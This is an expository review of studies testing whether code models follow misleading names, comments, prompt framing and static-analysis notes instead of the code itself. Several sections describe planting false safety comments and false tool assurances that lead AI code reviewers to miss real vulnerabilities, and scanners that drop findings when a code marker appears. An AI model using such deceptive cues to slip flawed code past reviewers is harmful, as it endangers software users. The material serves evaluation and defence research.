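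Comparing two kinds of removal is harder still, because one may destroy more information than the other. Earlier researchers had found that distorting shapes reduced image networks' accuracy more than blurring textures did, and inferred that the networks relied more on shape. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) estimated how much harder each edit made it to tell the categories apart, using simple image measurements that didn't depend on the networks. When they compared edits that did similar damage by this measure, all five convolutional networks (a standard type of image classifier) lost more accuracy from blurring, which reversed the earlier conclusion.

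### Predicting the wrong answer

A substitution test avoids some of this trouble because the tester names a particular wrong answer beforehand and checks whether the model's errors match that answer or are spread among others.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) used pictures that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another. Image networks often classified these pictures by texture, while people more often classified them by shape.

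An early version of this check for code swapped the names of two built-in Python functions, `len`, which gives the length of something, and `print`, which displays it. The swap takes a single line at the top of a program, and after that line correct code has to call `print` to get a length. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) made 1,000 such tasks from real functions and compared the probabilities that models gave to the correct continuation and to one that ignored the swap. Every model in this test gave the wrong continuation the higher probability every time, and in the GPT-3 and OPT families the gap was generally wider for larger models. Chat models, which had to pick one of the two versions, did slightly better. Anthropic's were right 10–18% of the time, and GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 were right less than 4% of the time.

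The models may have ignored the swap because code that uses `len` normally is far more common, so the test can't show whether they relied on the name's usual meaning or repeated familiar text. The swap also changes what the names refer to, and a model has to notice this to answer correctly. Renaming a program's own variables doesn't change what the program does, so a model doesn't have to notice any special instruction.

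Jiang and colleagues point out that all such tests measure *cue preference* (which cue a model follows when two conflict), not *feature reliance* (how much the model's ordinary success depends on each cue). A model might follow a misleading function name but do perfectly well when the name is missing, because it can read the code when it has to. It helps to test for both on the same programs.

### Borrowed names in the Face/Off study

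Shen and colleagues did this with a set of renaming schemes that they call Face/Off. They compared each program's original names with three replacements:

- *perturbative* names, which are similar in meaning to the originals
- *anonymous* names, which are neutral placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`
- *confusing* names, which come from another program, the *donor*

They picked donors at random, though from a different category of program where the data had categories. They then matched the names by type and order of appearance, so that the donor's function name replaced the function name, its first parameter replaced the first parameter, and so on. Suppose the original program calculates an average:

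```python
def average(numbers):
    total = sum(numbers)
    return total / len(numbers)
```

If the donor is a function called `longest_word`, with a parameter `text` and a variable `words`, the result is:

```python
def longest_word(text):
    words = sum(text)
    return words / len(text)
```

This made-up function still calculates an average. The built-in names `sum` and `len` stay, as they did in neutral renaming. Shen and colleagues didn't require the donor to do something very different from the original, so some borrowed names may have fitted the code by chance, which would weaken the effect.

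They set four tasks. In *matching*, a model decides whether a description fits a piece of code. In *search*, it ranks pieces of code by how well they fit a description. In *summarisation*, it describes the code in one sentence, and in *completion*, it finishes a partly written function. The first three tasks used 600 samples from CodeSearchNet, a collection of real functions with their documentation, and the last used problems from the HumanEval benchmark.

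GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did every task except search. The researchers trained smaller models such as CodeBERT for search and summarisation, and tested OpenAI's text-embedding-3 on search. The newest of these models date from 2024, so the effects may differ in size for current models.

Every model scored lowest with the donor's names on all four tasks. In matching, Llama 3 70B scored 94.0% with the original names, 87.6% with neutral ones and 70.6% with the donor's. In search, a model earns 1 point if it ranks the right code first, half a point if second, a third if third, and so on. CodeBERT's average, multiplied by 100, fell from 93.1 with the original names to 72.8 with neutral ones and 37.1 with the donor's.

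These falls are still ambiguous. In matching, most of the loss came from models rejecting correct descriptions. A model might do that because it relied on the name `longest_word`, or because the clash between the name and the code made it more likely to reject any description. Llama 3 70B's results are clearer evidence of the names' influence. It accepted none of the wrong descriptions with the original names, but 18% of them with the donor's names.

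### Choosing between two descriptions

Shen and colleagues made the test directional by showing the models two descriptions, the program's own and the donor's, and asking which fitted the code. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Donor's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84 | 81.35 | 52.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63 | 98.63 | 73.27 |
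| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98 | 98.63 | 78.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98 | 98.98 | 76.11 |

Removing the names had almost no effect on three of the models, so they could evidently choose the right description from the remaining code. But when the programs had the donor's names, the same three models chose the donor's description for 21–27% of the programs.

With only two options, a confused model will also choose the donor's description about half the time. GPT-3.5-turbo's 52.39% could come from guessing, or from following the names on about half the programs and the code on the rest. The model had already lost 11 points with neutral names, so confusion is a serious possibility.

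Confusion is a less convincing explanation for GPT-4o-mini. If guessing caused its fall from 98.98% to 76.11%, it must have guessed on about 47% of the programs, although it made almost no errors when the names were meaningless. A simpler explanation is that it followed the donor's names on about 23% of the programs. A further control could test this directly by taking the names from a third program and offering the same two descriptions. Accuracy should fall just as far if misleading names merely confuse the model, but much less if the model picks the description that matches the names, since neither description would match them.

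Even so, three of the four models usually relied on the rest of the code rather than the names. They chose the correct description about three quarters of the time, even though every replaceable name fit the wrong one.

### Summaries and borrowed words

A summary can be wrong in many ways, so guessing is a less likely explanation when a summary shifts toward the description of the donor, the program that supplied the names. Shen and colleagues measured how much the wording of each summary of a renamed program overlapped with the program's own description, the donor's, and one chosen at random. The summaries resembled the donor's description more than the random one, but they resembled the program's own description most. The same pattern appeared when the researchers compared the summaries with ones the models had written earlier.

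The function's own name seems to matter most for summaries. When the researchers replaced only the function's name, the average score was 16.8, compared with 18.5 when they replaced only a parameter's name and 19.0 for a local variable's. Function names appeared only about once per program, while parameter and local variable names appeared two or three times, so the difference isn't due to how often the model saw the name.

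Word overlap is a crude measure of understanding, though. When Shen and colleagues put every word and symbol of the original programs, including the names, in random order, GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries scored 15.0, the same as its summaries of intact programs with neutral names.

A model can also repeat a misleading name without being misled by it. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to make scrambled JavaScript programs readable. One program simulated points that push each other apart, and Guzmán Lorenzo had named the strength of that push `attraction` before scrambling the code. The model kept this wrong name in its cleaned-up version every time, but in 15 of 17 runs its comments described what the code really did, for instance by calling the quantity a repulsion force. The exact count is uncertain because Guzmán Lorenzo was the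 only person judging the comments and knew which names were wrong.

The model's choice of names depended on the task. Telling it to check each name against the mathematics made no difference in 12 runs. When Guzmán Lorenzo asked for a fresh implementation instead, wrong names survived in one of five runs on this program and none of five on a second. The model also corrected the wrong names in code that hadn't been scrambled. Keeping a decoded name is arguably sensible when the task is to recover someone else's source code, but a test that counted borrowed words would have treated every retained name as a failure of understanding.

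### Finishing someone else's function

In the completion task, a model received the first line of a function and the beginning of its body. The researchers removed the written description of what the function should do. The model's continuation had to pass the benchmark's tests, and the table shows the percentage of functions that passed.

| Names | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | GPT-4o-mini |
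|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9 | 62.2 | 86.2 | 88.2 |
| Similar | 61.4 | 52.3 | 83.1 | 76.4 |
| Neutral | 65.4 | 58.3 | 89.4 | 83.9 |
| Donor's | 55.5 | 40.9 | 57.5 | 73.2 |

Neutral names did less harm here than names chosen to resemble the originals, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 performed slightly better with neutral names than with the real ones. Shen and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a near-synonym can bring in associations that a name like `var0` doesn't have. These exceptions show that a name with some relevant meaning isn't always better than a meaningless one.

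In one example, the original function was `mean_absolute_deviation`, which calculates the average distance of numbers from their mean. GPT-3.5-turbo was given the line of the body that computes the mean, and it completed the function correctly with the original names and with neutral ones. But under the borrowed name `even_odd_count`, it counted the even and odd numbers and returned the difference between the counts. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, this gives 0, but the right answer is 1.

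The wrong continuation matches the donor's name so closely that random confusion can't explain it. But the model's choice may have been reasonable. A line that calculates an average could begin many different functions, and without a description, the function's name is good evidence of what the programmer wanted. The model succeeded with neutral names, which suggests it had other information to go on. It may have remembered the problem from the benchmark, or used a sample result that the researchers' illustration shows as part of the input.

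### When the code settles the answer

Matching, summarising and completing code all involve its purpose, and names legitimately convey purpose. In the test where models chose among 15 types for each of 317 variables, however, nearby code determined the answer, and neutral names had made little difference. Shen and colleagues also tried replacing each variable's name with a real one associated with a different type.

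The misleading names had no consistent effect. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 89.0% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 90.2% to 87.4%, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 82.6% to 84.9%. Across both kinds of renaming, the changes from the original accuracy ranged from −3.2 to +2.2 points, and none was statistically significant. The only significant difference was between the two kinds of renaming. GPT-4o-mini did 5.4 points better with misleading names than with placeholders, the opposite of what we would expect if misleading names confused it.

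This result limits the main finding. The models didn't follow names blindly, and a wrong name did little harm when a few nearby lines gave the answer. Some of the large losses on the other tasks may therefore reflect questions on which names are reasonable evidence. But this edit was also much milder, changing one name and leaving the others in place, and most of the variables had simple types that the models found easy. The result doesn't show what would happen if every name in a program pointed to the wrong answer.

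Predicting a program's output is a better test of that, because the code fully determines the output but a reader may need many steps to reach it. On the 20 short functions that Le and colleagues took from a study of students, neutral names had made no difference to the two models that scored well, but misleading names lowered their accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 64.2% with neutral names and 51.8% with misleading ones, and SmolLM3-3B scored 44.0% and 34.2%. Nearly all the loss was on the ten JavaScript functions, so a few programs may be responsible for it. The students scored about 38% with either kind of name, and the most experienced students did better with misleading names than with neutral ones.

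Le and colleagues marked outputs only as right or wrong, so their results don't show whether the wrong outputs were the ones the names suggested. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) checked this on 45 short Python functions. They made two altered versions of each function. In one, they changed only a word in a name or comment, such as "even" to "odd". In the other, they changed only the code, so that a function still described as testing for even numbers now tested for odd ones.

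The second version reverses the usual substitution: it keeps the cue and changes the right answer. A model that follows the code should change its answer, while one that follows the words should repeat the old one. Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did badly on both versions. Their accuracy fell by an average of 39.7 percentage points, and up to 49% of their answers were the wrong output that the words suggested. That share could include some mistakes that the words didn't cause, because any wrong value matches the misleading word when a function returns only true or false. The researchers also kept only functions on which the conflict affected at least one of the four models, which makes the effect look larger than it would be on a random sample.

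They then looked for the conflict inside the models. They ran a model on both versions of a function, copied its internal state at one word and one layer from the first run into the second, and checked whether its preferred output changed. Copying the state at the altered word, early in the network, switched the preference almost completely, as expected, since this is nearly the same as changing the word itself. Copying the state at a few later words, which were identical in both versions, typically produced about half of the full shift, so the misleading word had affected how the model processed other parts of the program.

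### Code that adds nothing

GPT-3.5-turbo's large losses should be interpreted with particular caution because the model was sensitive to other edits too. The useless code that Shen and colleagues inserted as a control lowered its matching score sharply even with the original names in place, but lowered the other three models' scores by less than one point each. Borrowed names add no extra lines, so this control doesn't apply to them directly, but it is another reason to give more weight to the other models' results.

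The control's effect also varied by task. In summarization, the same block slightly raised GPT-3.5-turbo's score, from 18.8 to 19.0, and lowered DeepSeek-Coder-V2's from 19.9 to 17.1. An edit shown to be harmless in one task may therefore not be harmless in another.

### Attempts to remove the effect

A warning should help if the models were misled only because they didn't expect false names. Shen and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt for the summarisation task. One added examples of programs with altered names and correct summaries. The other told the model that the names might have been changed and asked it to replace them with neutral ones before answering. Several scores on programs with donor names improved, and scores on the original programs hardly changed, but a gap between the two remained under every prompt. GPT-3.5-turbo's best result was still below its result on programs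 where the researchers had put in neutral names themselves. Using a tool to replace the names is therefore safer than asking the model to do it.

Training helped more but had a drawback. The researchers trained three smaller models to write summaries on programs with their original names, programs with neutral names, or an equal mix of both. The table shows the results for one of the models, CodeT5. Higher scores mean more overlap with the reference summary.

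| CodeT5 trained on | Tested on original names | Neutral names | Donor's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 22.6 | 16.8 | 11.7 |
| Neutral names | 20.9 | 19.2 | 15.0 |
| Equal mixture | 22.7 | 19.3 | 12.3 |

Training on neutral names almost halved the gap between original and donor names, but it also made the model worse at summarising ordinary code. Training on the mixture avoided that loss and helped just as much when names were missing, but it helped little when names were false. The other two models showed much the same pattern. The mixture still includes many programs with informative names, so using names still helps the model during training, and it includes no programs with wrong names.

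## Changing comments and the information around the code

A tester can delete the comments from most programs without changing what the computer runs. Names are harder to replace because every definition and call must still match. A comment can also reveal more than a name does, since a programmer can write the whole answer in it, as with the word FLAW in `copy_bad`. But some comments state a fact that isn't in the code shown, such as a promise that the rest of the program will never pass in more than 16 bytes.

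### Three edits to one comment

The correct answer is "vulnerable" for every version of `copy_bad` in this table.

| Version | Comment beside the `memcpy` call | Answer it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Original | FLAW | Vulnerable |
| Deleted | (no comment) | None |
| Neutral | copy the input into the buffer | None |
| False | n is at most 16, checked above | Safe |

The tester should rename the function first, because the word "bad" in its name would otherwise still point to the right answer.

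Deleting the comment is cue removal, writing the false one is cue substitution, and the neutral comment serves as a control.

A reader can refute the false comment by looking at the lines above the copy, which contain no check. If the comment were instead that every caller keeps n to 16 or less, a reader could not confirm or refute it from the function alone. If that comment is true, the overflow never happens in this program, although a new caller that passes a larger n could still cause it. A model that answers "safe" may then be using the comment sensibly. To avoid this ambiguity, the tester can use only false statements that the visible code contradicts, or show the model the callers too.

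A comment can also change the result without influencing the model. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) describes scanners that automatically drop a finding, or skip a whole file, when the code contains a certain marker. The tester therefore has to check the model's answer as well as the scanner's final report.

### False comments in program tracing

In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models to predict the outputs of short Python programs, using 1,279 questions from CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench. They deleted all comments to get a clean baseline and then added false ones. Some were general descriptions that contradicted the code, placed beside statements such as loops, conditions and returns. Others were plausible but wrong hints about how the program behaves.

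When the models had to answer immediately, the false descriptions lowered accuracy by an average of 13.5 percentage points and the false hints by 11.1. Neutral renaming lowered it by only 4.6 points.

None of the edits added harmless comments, so clutter could explain part of the loss. Inserting useless code, which is a rough control for clutter, lowered scores by 6.5 points. The contrast was sharper on LiveCodeBench, where useless code lowered scores by 3.9 points, false descriptions by 16.0 and false hints by 17.8. False messages in `print` statements lowered scores about as much as false descriptions in comments, so the effect came from the words and wasn't specific to comments.

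False comments misled the models less when they reasoned step by step before answering. Relative to the baseline score, false descriptions lowered scores by an average of 15% with reasoning, compared with 24% without it, and false hints lowered them by 6% instead of 20%. Telling models to ignore the comments helped mainly when they also reasoned first. With false descriptions in the LiveCodeBench programs, this instruction raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 39.7% to 41.8% when it answered immediately, and from 70.2% to 82.1% when it reasoned first. Without any comments, the model scored 67.8% when it answered immediately and 92.1% with reasoning.

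Models trained to reason at length did better still, except for OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-R1 lost only 0.6 points on the LiveCodeBench questions when the programs contained false hints. At its low reasoning setting, o3-mini got 99.0% of the questions right without comments but lost 19.6 points with the false hints. At its high setting, it got every question right without comments but lost 28.4 points. Evidently o3-mini could trace these programs, but the false hints still led it to give wrong outputs for some of them. The scores don't show how many of those wrong outputs were the ones the hints suggested.

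When Lam and colleagues reversed the task, giving a model the output and asking for an input that would produce it, scores with the false descriptions rose by about 4% relative to the baseline. Several inputs can be correct in this task, and a false description sometimes led a model to skip part of the code and still reach one of them. Someone who tested only this task might have concluded that the models weren't following the comments.

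### False comments in vulnerability detection

Thornton (2026) got a very different result in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*. Thornton wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known vulnerability. Eight models reviewed every program without comments, and again with comments that falsely presented the code as safe, for instance by referring to an earlier security review.

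The table shows the share of flaws each model found. Sonar Pro has paired results for only 75 programs because of technical errors.

| Model | No comments | False assurances | Newly missed | Newly found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
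| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

None of the changes was statistically significant. More elaborate false comments, which Thornton tried on 30 of the programs, worked no better.

Thornton also counted 28 cases, across three prompts, in which a commercial model found a flaw in the bare code but missed it when the false comments were present. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* mentions these cases alongside the overall result, but they are weak evidence that the comments did harm. Fourteen of them occurred with the standard prompt, and with that prompt the same five models also found 13 flaws with the false comments that they had missed in the bare code. The paper also reports that a false safety comment made an auditing tool called RepoAudit drop a real finding, but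 this happened in only one of three runs, so it is no stronger as evidence.

Llama 3.3 70B's verdict changed on 23 programs, although its score moved by only one point. Thornton ran each version once, so nobody knows how many verdicts would have changed if the model had reviewed the same text twice.

The study could also have missed a modest effect. If the comments had caused five new misses and no new finds in 100 programs, the test would have given a p-value of 0.063, just short of significance. Yet Thornton considers a five-point loss large enough to matter in practice.

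Another concern is that the scoring counted a response as a success if it contained one of several keywords for the flaw. A comment that names the flaw in order to deny it gives the model a keyword to repeat. Thornton argues that any such error cancels out because both versions use the same keyword list, but the bare code has no comment to copy from. In an audit of 14 responses to the more elaborate comments, one had merely echoed the comment.

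Every program was vulnerable, so the study couldn't measure false alarms. If mentions of security reviews made a model more likely to label any code vulnerable, its score would rise even if it were no better at distinguishing vulnerable code from safe code.

Thornton tried deleting the comments as a defence and concluded that this hurts weaker models, because DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% to 89%. But DeepSeek Chat also scored 89% on the bare code, and the same four-point difference wasn't significant in the main test. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did better after the deletion, with rates of 96.9% and 95.9%.

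### Why the two results differ

Thornton contrasts this finding with an average loss of 23.2% in *CodeCrash*, but this comparison makes the gap look bigger than it is. Half the weight of that average comes from programs with neutral names, useless code and rewritten conditions, so it doesn't measure the effect of misleading text alone.

Still, false comments clearly hurt performance in one study and not in the other. Newer models can't fully explain the difference, because both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. On LiveCodeBench, false descriptions lowered their scores by 9.6 and 7.0 points, respectively, and false hints lowered them by 10.2 and 22.3. In Thornton's test, their detection rates changed by one or two points.

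The difference between the tasks is probably more important. Predicting an output can take many steps, and one mistake can make the answer wrong. Many common vulnerabilities can be recognised from a line or two of code, such as a database query that the program builds by joining pieces of text. Thornton suggests that models recognise such patterns regardless of the comments. The largest losses in CodeCrash also occurred when models had to answer immediately. Qwen 2.5 72B's relative loss from false hints, averaged over both benchmarks, was 25% without step-by-step reasoning and 7% with it.

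### A detector that never receives comments

Another way to stop comments from influencing a detector is to withhold them. *LLMxCPG* (Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a program into a graph of its structure and data flow, extracts only the statements connected with a possible flaw, and gives them to a language model to judge. The extracts never contain comments, so deleting the comments beforehand left every score the same.

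The model does receive the names of the functions' parameters, and replacing them with random names lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 55.5% on one collection and raised it from 72.5% to 73.8% on another. A drawback of withholding comments is that the system can't use a true comment about what the callers guarantee.

### The author, the wording and an earlier verdict

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) changed only the text around the code in the prompt, which, unlike comments, is not part of the program. The study tested eight models on real functions: 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions, their 435 repaired versions, 1,242 vulnerable Java functions and 970 vulnerable Python functions.

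They tried three kinds of cue, each in a reassuring and an alarming form.

| Cue | Reassuring | Alarming |
|---|---|---|
| Author | A principal security engineer wrote the code | A newly hired junior developer wrote it |
| Wording | Recognising safe code prevents needless delays | Missing vulnerable code can lead to a serious breach |
| Earlier verdict | An automated analysis marked the code safe | An automated analysis marked it vulnerable |

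Each cue also had a second version. The one for wording asked the model either to verify that the code followed security guidelines or to identify violations of them.

Average susceptibility was 33.2% for wording, 23.5% for earlier verdicts and 18.4% for the author. Shahriar and colleagues calculated susceptibility by taking the absolute difference between a model's detection rates with the alarming and reassuring forms and dividing it by the detection rate with a neutral prompt. If a model finds 60% of the flaws with the neutral prompt, a difference of 20 percentage points gives a susceptibility of 33%.

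The next table shows how switching the cues above from reassuring to alarming changed the share of C and C++ functions that five of the models flagged, in percentage points. The first number in each cell is the change for vulnerable functions. The second is the change for repaired functions, where any flag is a false alarm.

| Model | Author | Wording | Earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +17.6 / +18.4 | +35.0 / +36.8 | +40.9 / +44.6 |
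| DeepSeek V3.1 | +16.9 / +16.1 | +19.8 / +23.1 | +25.4 / +20.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4.4 / −5.8 | +21.5 / +21.7 | −9.3 / −10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 / −1.6 | +13.6 / +18.7 | +28.1 / +32.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 / +3.4 | +19.9 / +20.6 | +4.3 / +5.3 |

The two numbers in each cell are nearly always close. Across all the models and cues, each extra point of detection came with about one extra point of false alarms. The alarming cues made most models more likely to call code vulnerable, but no better at telling a vulnerable function from a repaired one. About half of their alarms were wrong whatever the cue, the same as if they had guessed on a collection with equal numbers of vulnerable and repaired functions.

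In one check, GPT-5.2 correctly changed its verdict on nine vulnerable functions from "safe" to "vulnerable" when the prompt named the senior engineer as the author. It identified the actual flaw in only two of them and part of the flaw in two more.

GPT-5.2 generally went against the author and earlier-verdict cues in the table. It found fewer flaws in code that an analysis had supposedly marked vulnerable than in code supposedly marked safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6's total barely changed with the author, partly because changes in its individual verdicts cancelled out. It flagged 12 vulnerable functions only when they were attributed to the junior developer and 15 others only when they were attributed to the senior engineer.

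Shahriar and colleagues repeated the tests three times on a subset of the functions, using every model except Gemini. The differences typically varied by about three points between runs, so chance can't explain the large ones.

Comparison with the neutral prompt shows which form of a cue had more effect. The sentence about needless delays lowered detection by 25 points on average, while the one about a serious breach hardly changed it. In the second version of the wording cue, the alarming form had the larger effect. Asking for violations raised detection by 16 points, while asking for verification lowered it by 3.5.

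Some of this behaviour may be reasonable. A human reviewer might inspect a beginner's code more closely, for example. Shahriar and colleagues answer that closer inspection shouldn't produce more false alarms. Their argument rules out closer inspection as the explanation, but a reviewer might also require less evidence before flagging a beginner's code, which would increase both detection and false alarms. Similarly, a prompt that stresses the consequences of delays or breaches indicates which mistake the model should avoid. Even so, whether each function was vulnerable depended only on its code, which hadn't changed.

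This experiment is the closest match to Hans reading his questioner. Pfungst could ask Hans for the same sum and get a different number by changing only his posture. Here too, the question stays the same and the cue comes from the person asking, so an unfamiliar edit to the code can't explain a different answer. The person may give the cue unintentionally. A programmer who suspects a flaw will naturally ask the model to find it, and one who expects none may ask it to confirm that the code is safe. If the model agrees, its answer can look like an independent finding when it partly reflects what the programmer already believed.

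But Hans depended on his cue more than the models did on theirs. The models also gave verdicts with the neutral prompt, and the cues only made one verdict more likely.

The cues also mattered less when the flaw was easy to see. Changing the author altered detection by an average of 17.0 points for flaws that require following the program's state, such as using memory after releasing it, and by 8.6 points for flaws with a recognisable form, such as writing past the end of a buffer. This may help explain why comments had so little effect in Thornton's study, where GPT-5.2 found 93% of the flaws in bare code.

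### Reports from analysis tools

A bare statement that a tool marked the code safe gives the model nothing specific to check. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026) tested more detailed notes, like those that static analysis tools produce. Each note concerned a particular operation in a C or C++ function, and the model could check it against the code.

Liu and Gao created two kinds of false note for the model. A *false assurance* is a note that a missing check exists. For `copy_bad`, it could be a note that an earlier line limits n to 16. A *false alarm* is a note that a check is missing from a repaired function that has one. They compared each kind with true notes about the same operations, so the presence of notes alone couldn't explain the results.

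False assurances did the most harm. deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. It lost ten correct verdicts and gained one. In a follow-up, four of seven newer models lost 13 to 19 points.

False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy for any of the 11 model configurations. deepseek-chat did better with them, correctly clearing 79% of the repaired functions, compared with 67% when the notes were true. This may be because, in its answers, the model usually went to the line when a note described a check as missing, found the check and rejected the note. When a note described a check as present, the model often just repeated this as fact. By a conservative count, it disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

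In the follow-up, false assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by an average of 11 points, while false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 6. A general change in willingness to raise an alarm, as Shahriar and colleagues found, would have moved verdicts about equally in both directions. A specific alarm may have done less harm than a general one because it gives the model a place to look.

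The false assurances might also have been harder to refute, since it is harder to establish that a check is missing than to find one that exists. To test this, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat only to check the notes. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. The model could therefore detect most of the false assurances but often didn't check them while judging the function. Difficulty may still have played some part, because among 57 pairs of functions, the model refuted every false note for 48 of the repaired versions but only 36 of the vulnerable ones.

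Instructions to be careful did not reliably help. Presenting the assurances as claims that still needed checking raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% on new functions, which could be chance. Checking the notes in a separate step and showing the model which ones the code contradicted worked better, raising detection from 54% to 66% on another unseen set. The same method raised the detection rate of a second model, qwen-plus, from 78% to 84%, which could also be chance.

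True notes helped less in Liu and Gao's tests than Thornton's earlier result might suggest. Thornton found that adding a static analysis tool's findings to the prompt raised detection to 96.9%, the best result of the four defences in that study. But every program there contained a flaw that such tools could detect, so a model could succeed by repeating the tool's finding. Liu and Gao also included repaired functions, on which a model loses points if it just raises more alarms. Showing all the true notes improved the accuracy of the two DeepSeek configurations they tested by only about two points, a difference that could be due to chance.

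## Checking the reason a model gives for a correct verdict

A tester can also look for wrong reasons by asking the model to name the flaw, point to the line and explain the cause, then comparing the answer with the known flaw. For `copy_bad`, a correct answer would be that the `memcpy` call can overflow the buffer because nothing limits n to 16.

Hans couldn't explain how he got his answers, and asking his questioners didn't help. In the introduction to Pfungst's book, Stumpf recalled people "of unimpeachable honor" who sincerely but wrongly insisted that they hadn't made the slightest sign.

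A model's stated reason can be wrong about the code, or correct but have little to do with how the model reached its verdict. Comparing the reason with the known flaw detects only the first problem.

### Grading the stated cause

Lu and colleagues collected 114 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in real software, each with its repaired version. Ten models judged all 228 pieces of code and stated a root cause, once with a basic prompt and once with a prompt that named the type of flaw to look for.

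GPT-5 wrote a reference diagnosis of each flaw from the vulnerability record, the repair and the developers' discussions. Two of the researchers worked out 100 of the causes without seeing GPT-5's diagnoses, and all 100 matched. People also settled the other 14, where the evidence seemed to conflict. GPT-5 then compared each model's stated cause with the reference. It rejected answers that named the wrong variable, function or check, left out an essential step, or were too generic. When the researchers graded 400 answers by hand, they found GPT-5 wrong in 9% of its rejections and 1.5% of its acceptances.

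Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with faulty reasoning. The share was 34.6% with the basic prompt and 26.1% with the prompt that named the flaw type and so revealed part of the correct reason. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labeled a function vulnerable but attributed the flaw to a call to `sprintf`. The real flaw was a call to `strncpy`, which the model described as "good practice", so a developer who trusted this explanation would have repaired the wrong line.

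These faulty reasons could come from guessing rather than from cues, because a model that guesses is often right and then has to give some reason. Only 52.5% of all verdicts were correct, and half of the code was vulnerable, so guessing would have done nearly as well. With the basic prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged over 80% of the vulnerable code but named the right cause for less than 10% of it. The 30.3% also includes correct "safe" verdicts on repaired code, which no longer contains the flaw.

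Lu and colleagues identified 12 classes of error in the answers they graded by hand. One is looking at the wrong part of the code. Four are misreadings of what the code does, such as losing track of how data moves through it. Four are logical errors, such as ignoring a check that refutes the conclusion. The other three involve invented, far-fetched or repetitive content. Misreadings and logical errors were the most common in every model.

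One of the faults of logic is mistaking a superficial feature of the code for the cause, such as saying that `copy_bad` is vulnerable simply because it calls `memcpy`. But counting such answers doesn't measure how much a model relies on cues, because the count includes only features the model mentions. A model that based its verdict on the word "bad" and then named the missing check would get full marks.

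### Stated causes after an edit

Lu and colleagues also graded the causes that models stated for 100 Juliet programs, before and after edits that don't change a program's behaviour, such as renaming variables and inserting code that never runs. They used a version of F1, scaled from 0 to 100, that counts a "vulnerable" verdict with the wrong cause as a miss. After the edits, the average score fell from 53.5 to 26.8 with the basic prompt and from 62.0 to 47.5 with the prompt that named the flaw type. Lu and colleagues report these falls as 26.7% and 14.5%, but those figures are percentage points, and the first score actually fell by about half.

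| Model | Basic prompt, before edits | After | Flaw type named, before edits | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.5 | 11.9 | 67.3 | 47.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0 | 24.1 | 51.5 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | 22.9 | 96.0 | 80.0 |
| Grok-4 | 69.2 | 23.6 | 92.8 | 72.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 lost about two thirds of their scores with the basic prompt but much less when told what type of flaw to look for, so they could evidently still find the cause in most of the edited programs. Claude Sonnet 4 improved in one condition, and the researchers noticed that it had recognised the edits. It also flagged code more often, so it found more of the flaws, but a larger share of its alarms were wrong.

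The scores don't show which of the 26 kinds of edit caused the fall, or how much of it came from changed verdicts and how much from changed reasons. It is also unclear whether the unedited programs still had their telltale names and comments. If they did, removing them could explain part of the fall.

Systems that can search the rest of a project may do better. In a small test on other real code, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex scored 78.5 and 81.4 with the basic prompt, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 without that ability scored about 70.

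### Auditing the steps

Lu and colleagues' method works only when the tester already knows the flaw. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit called VERA that doesn't need a known answer, because it checks whether an explanation matches the code and whether it contradicts itself.

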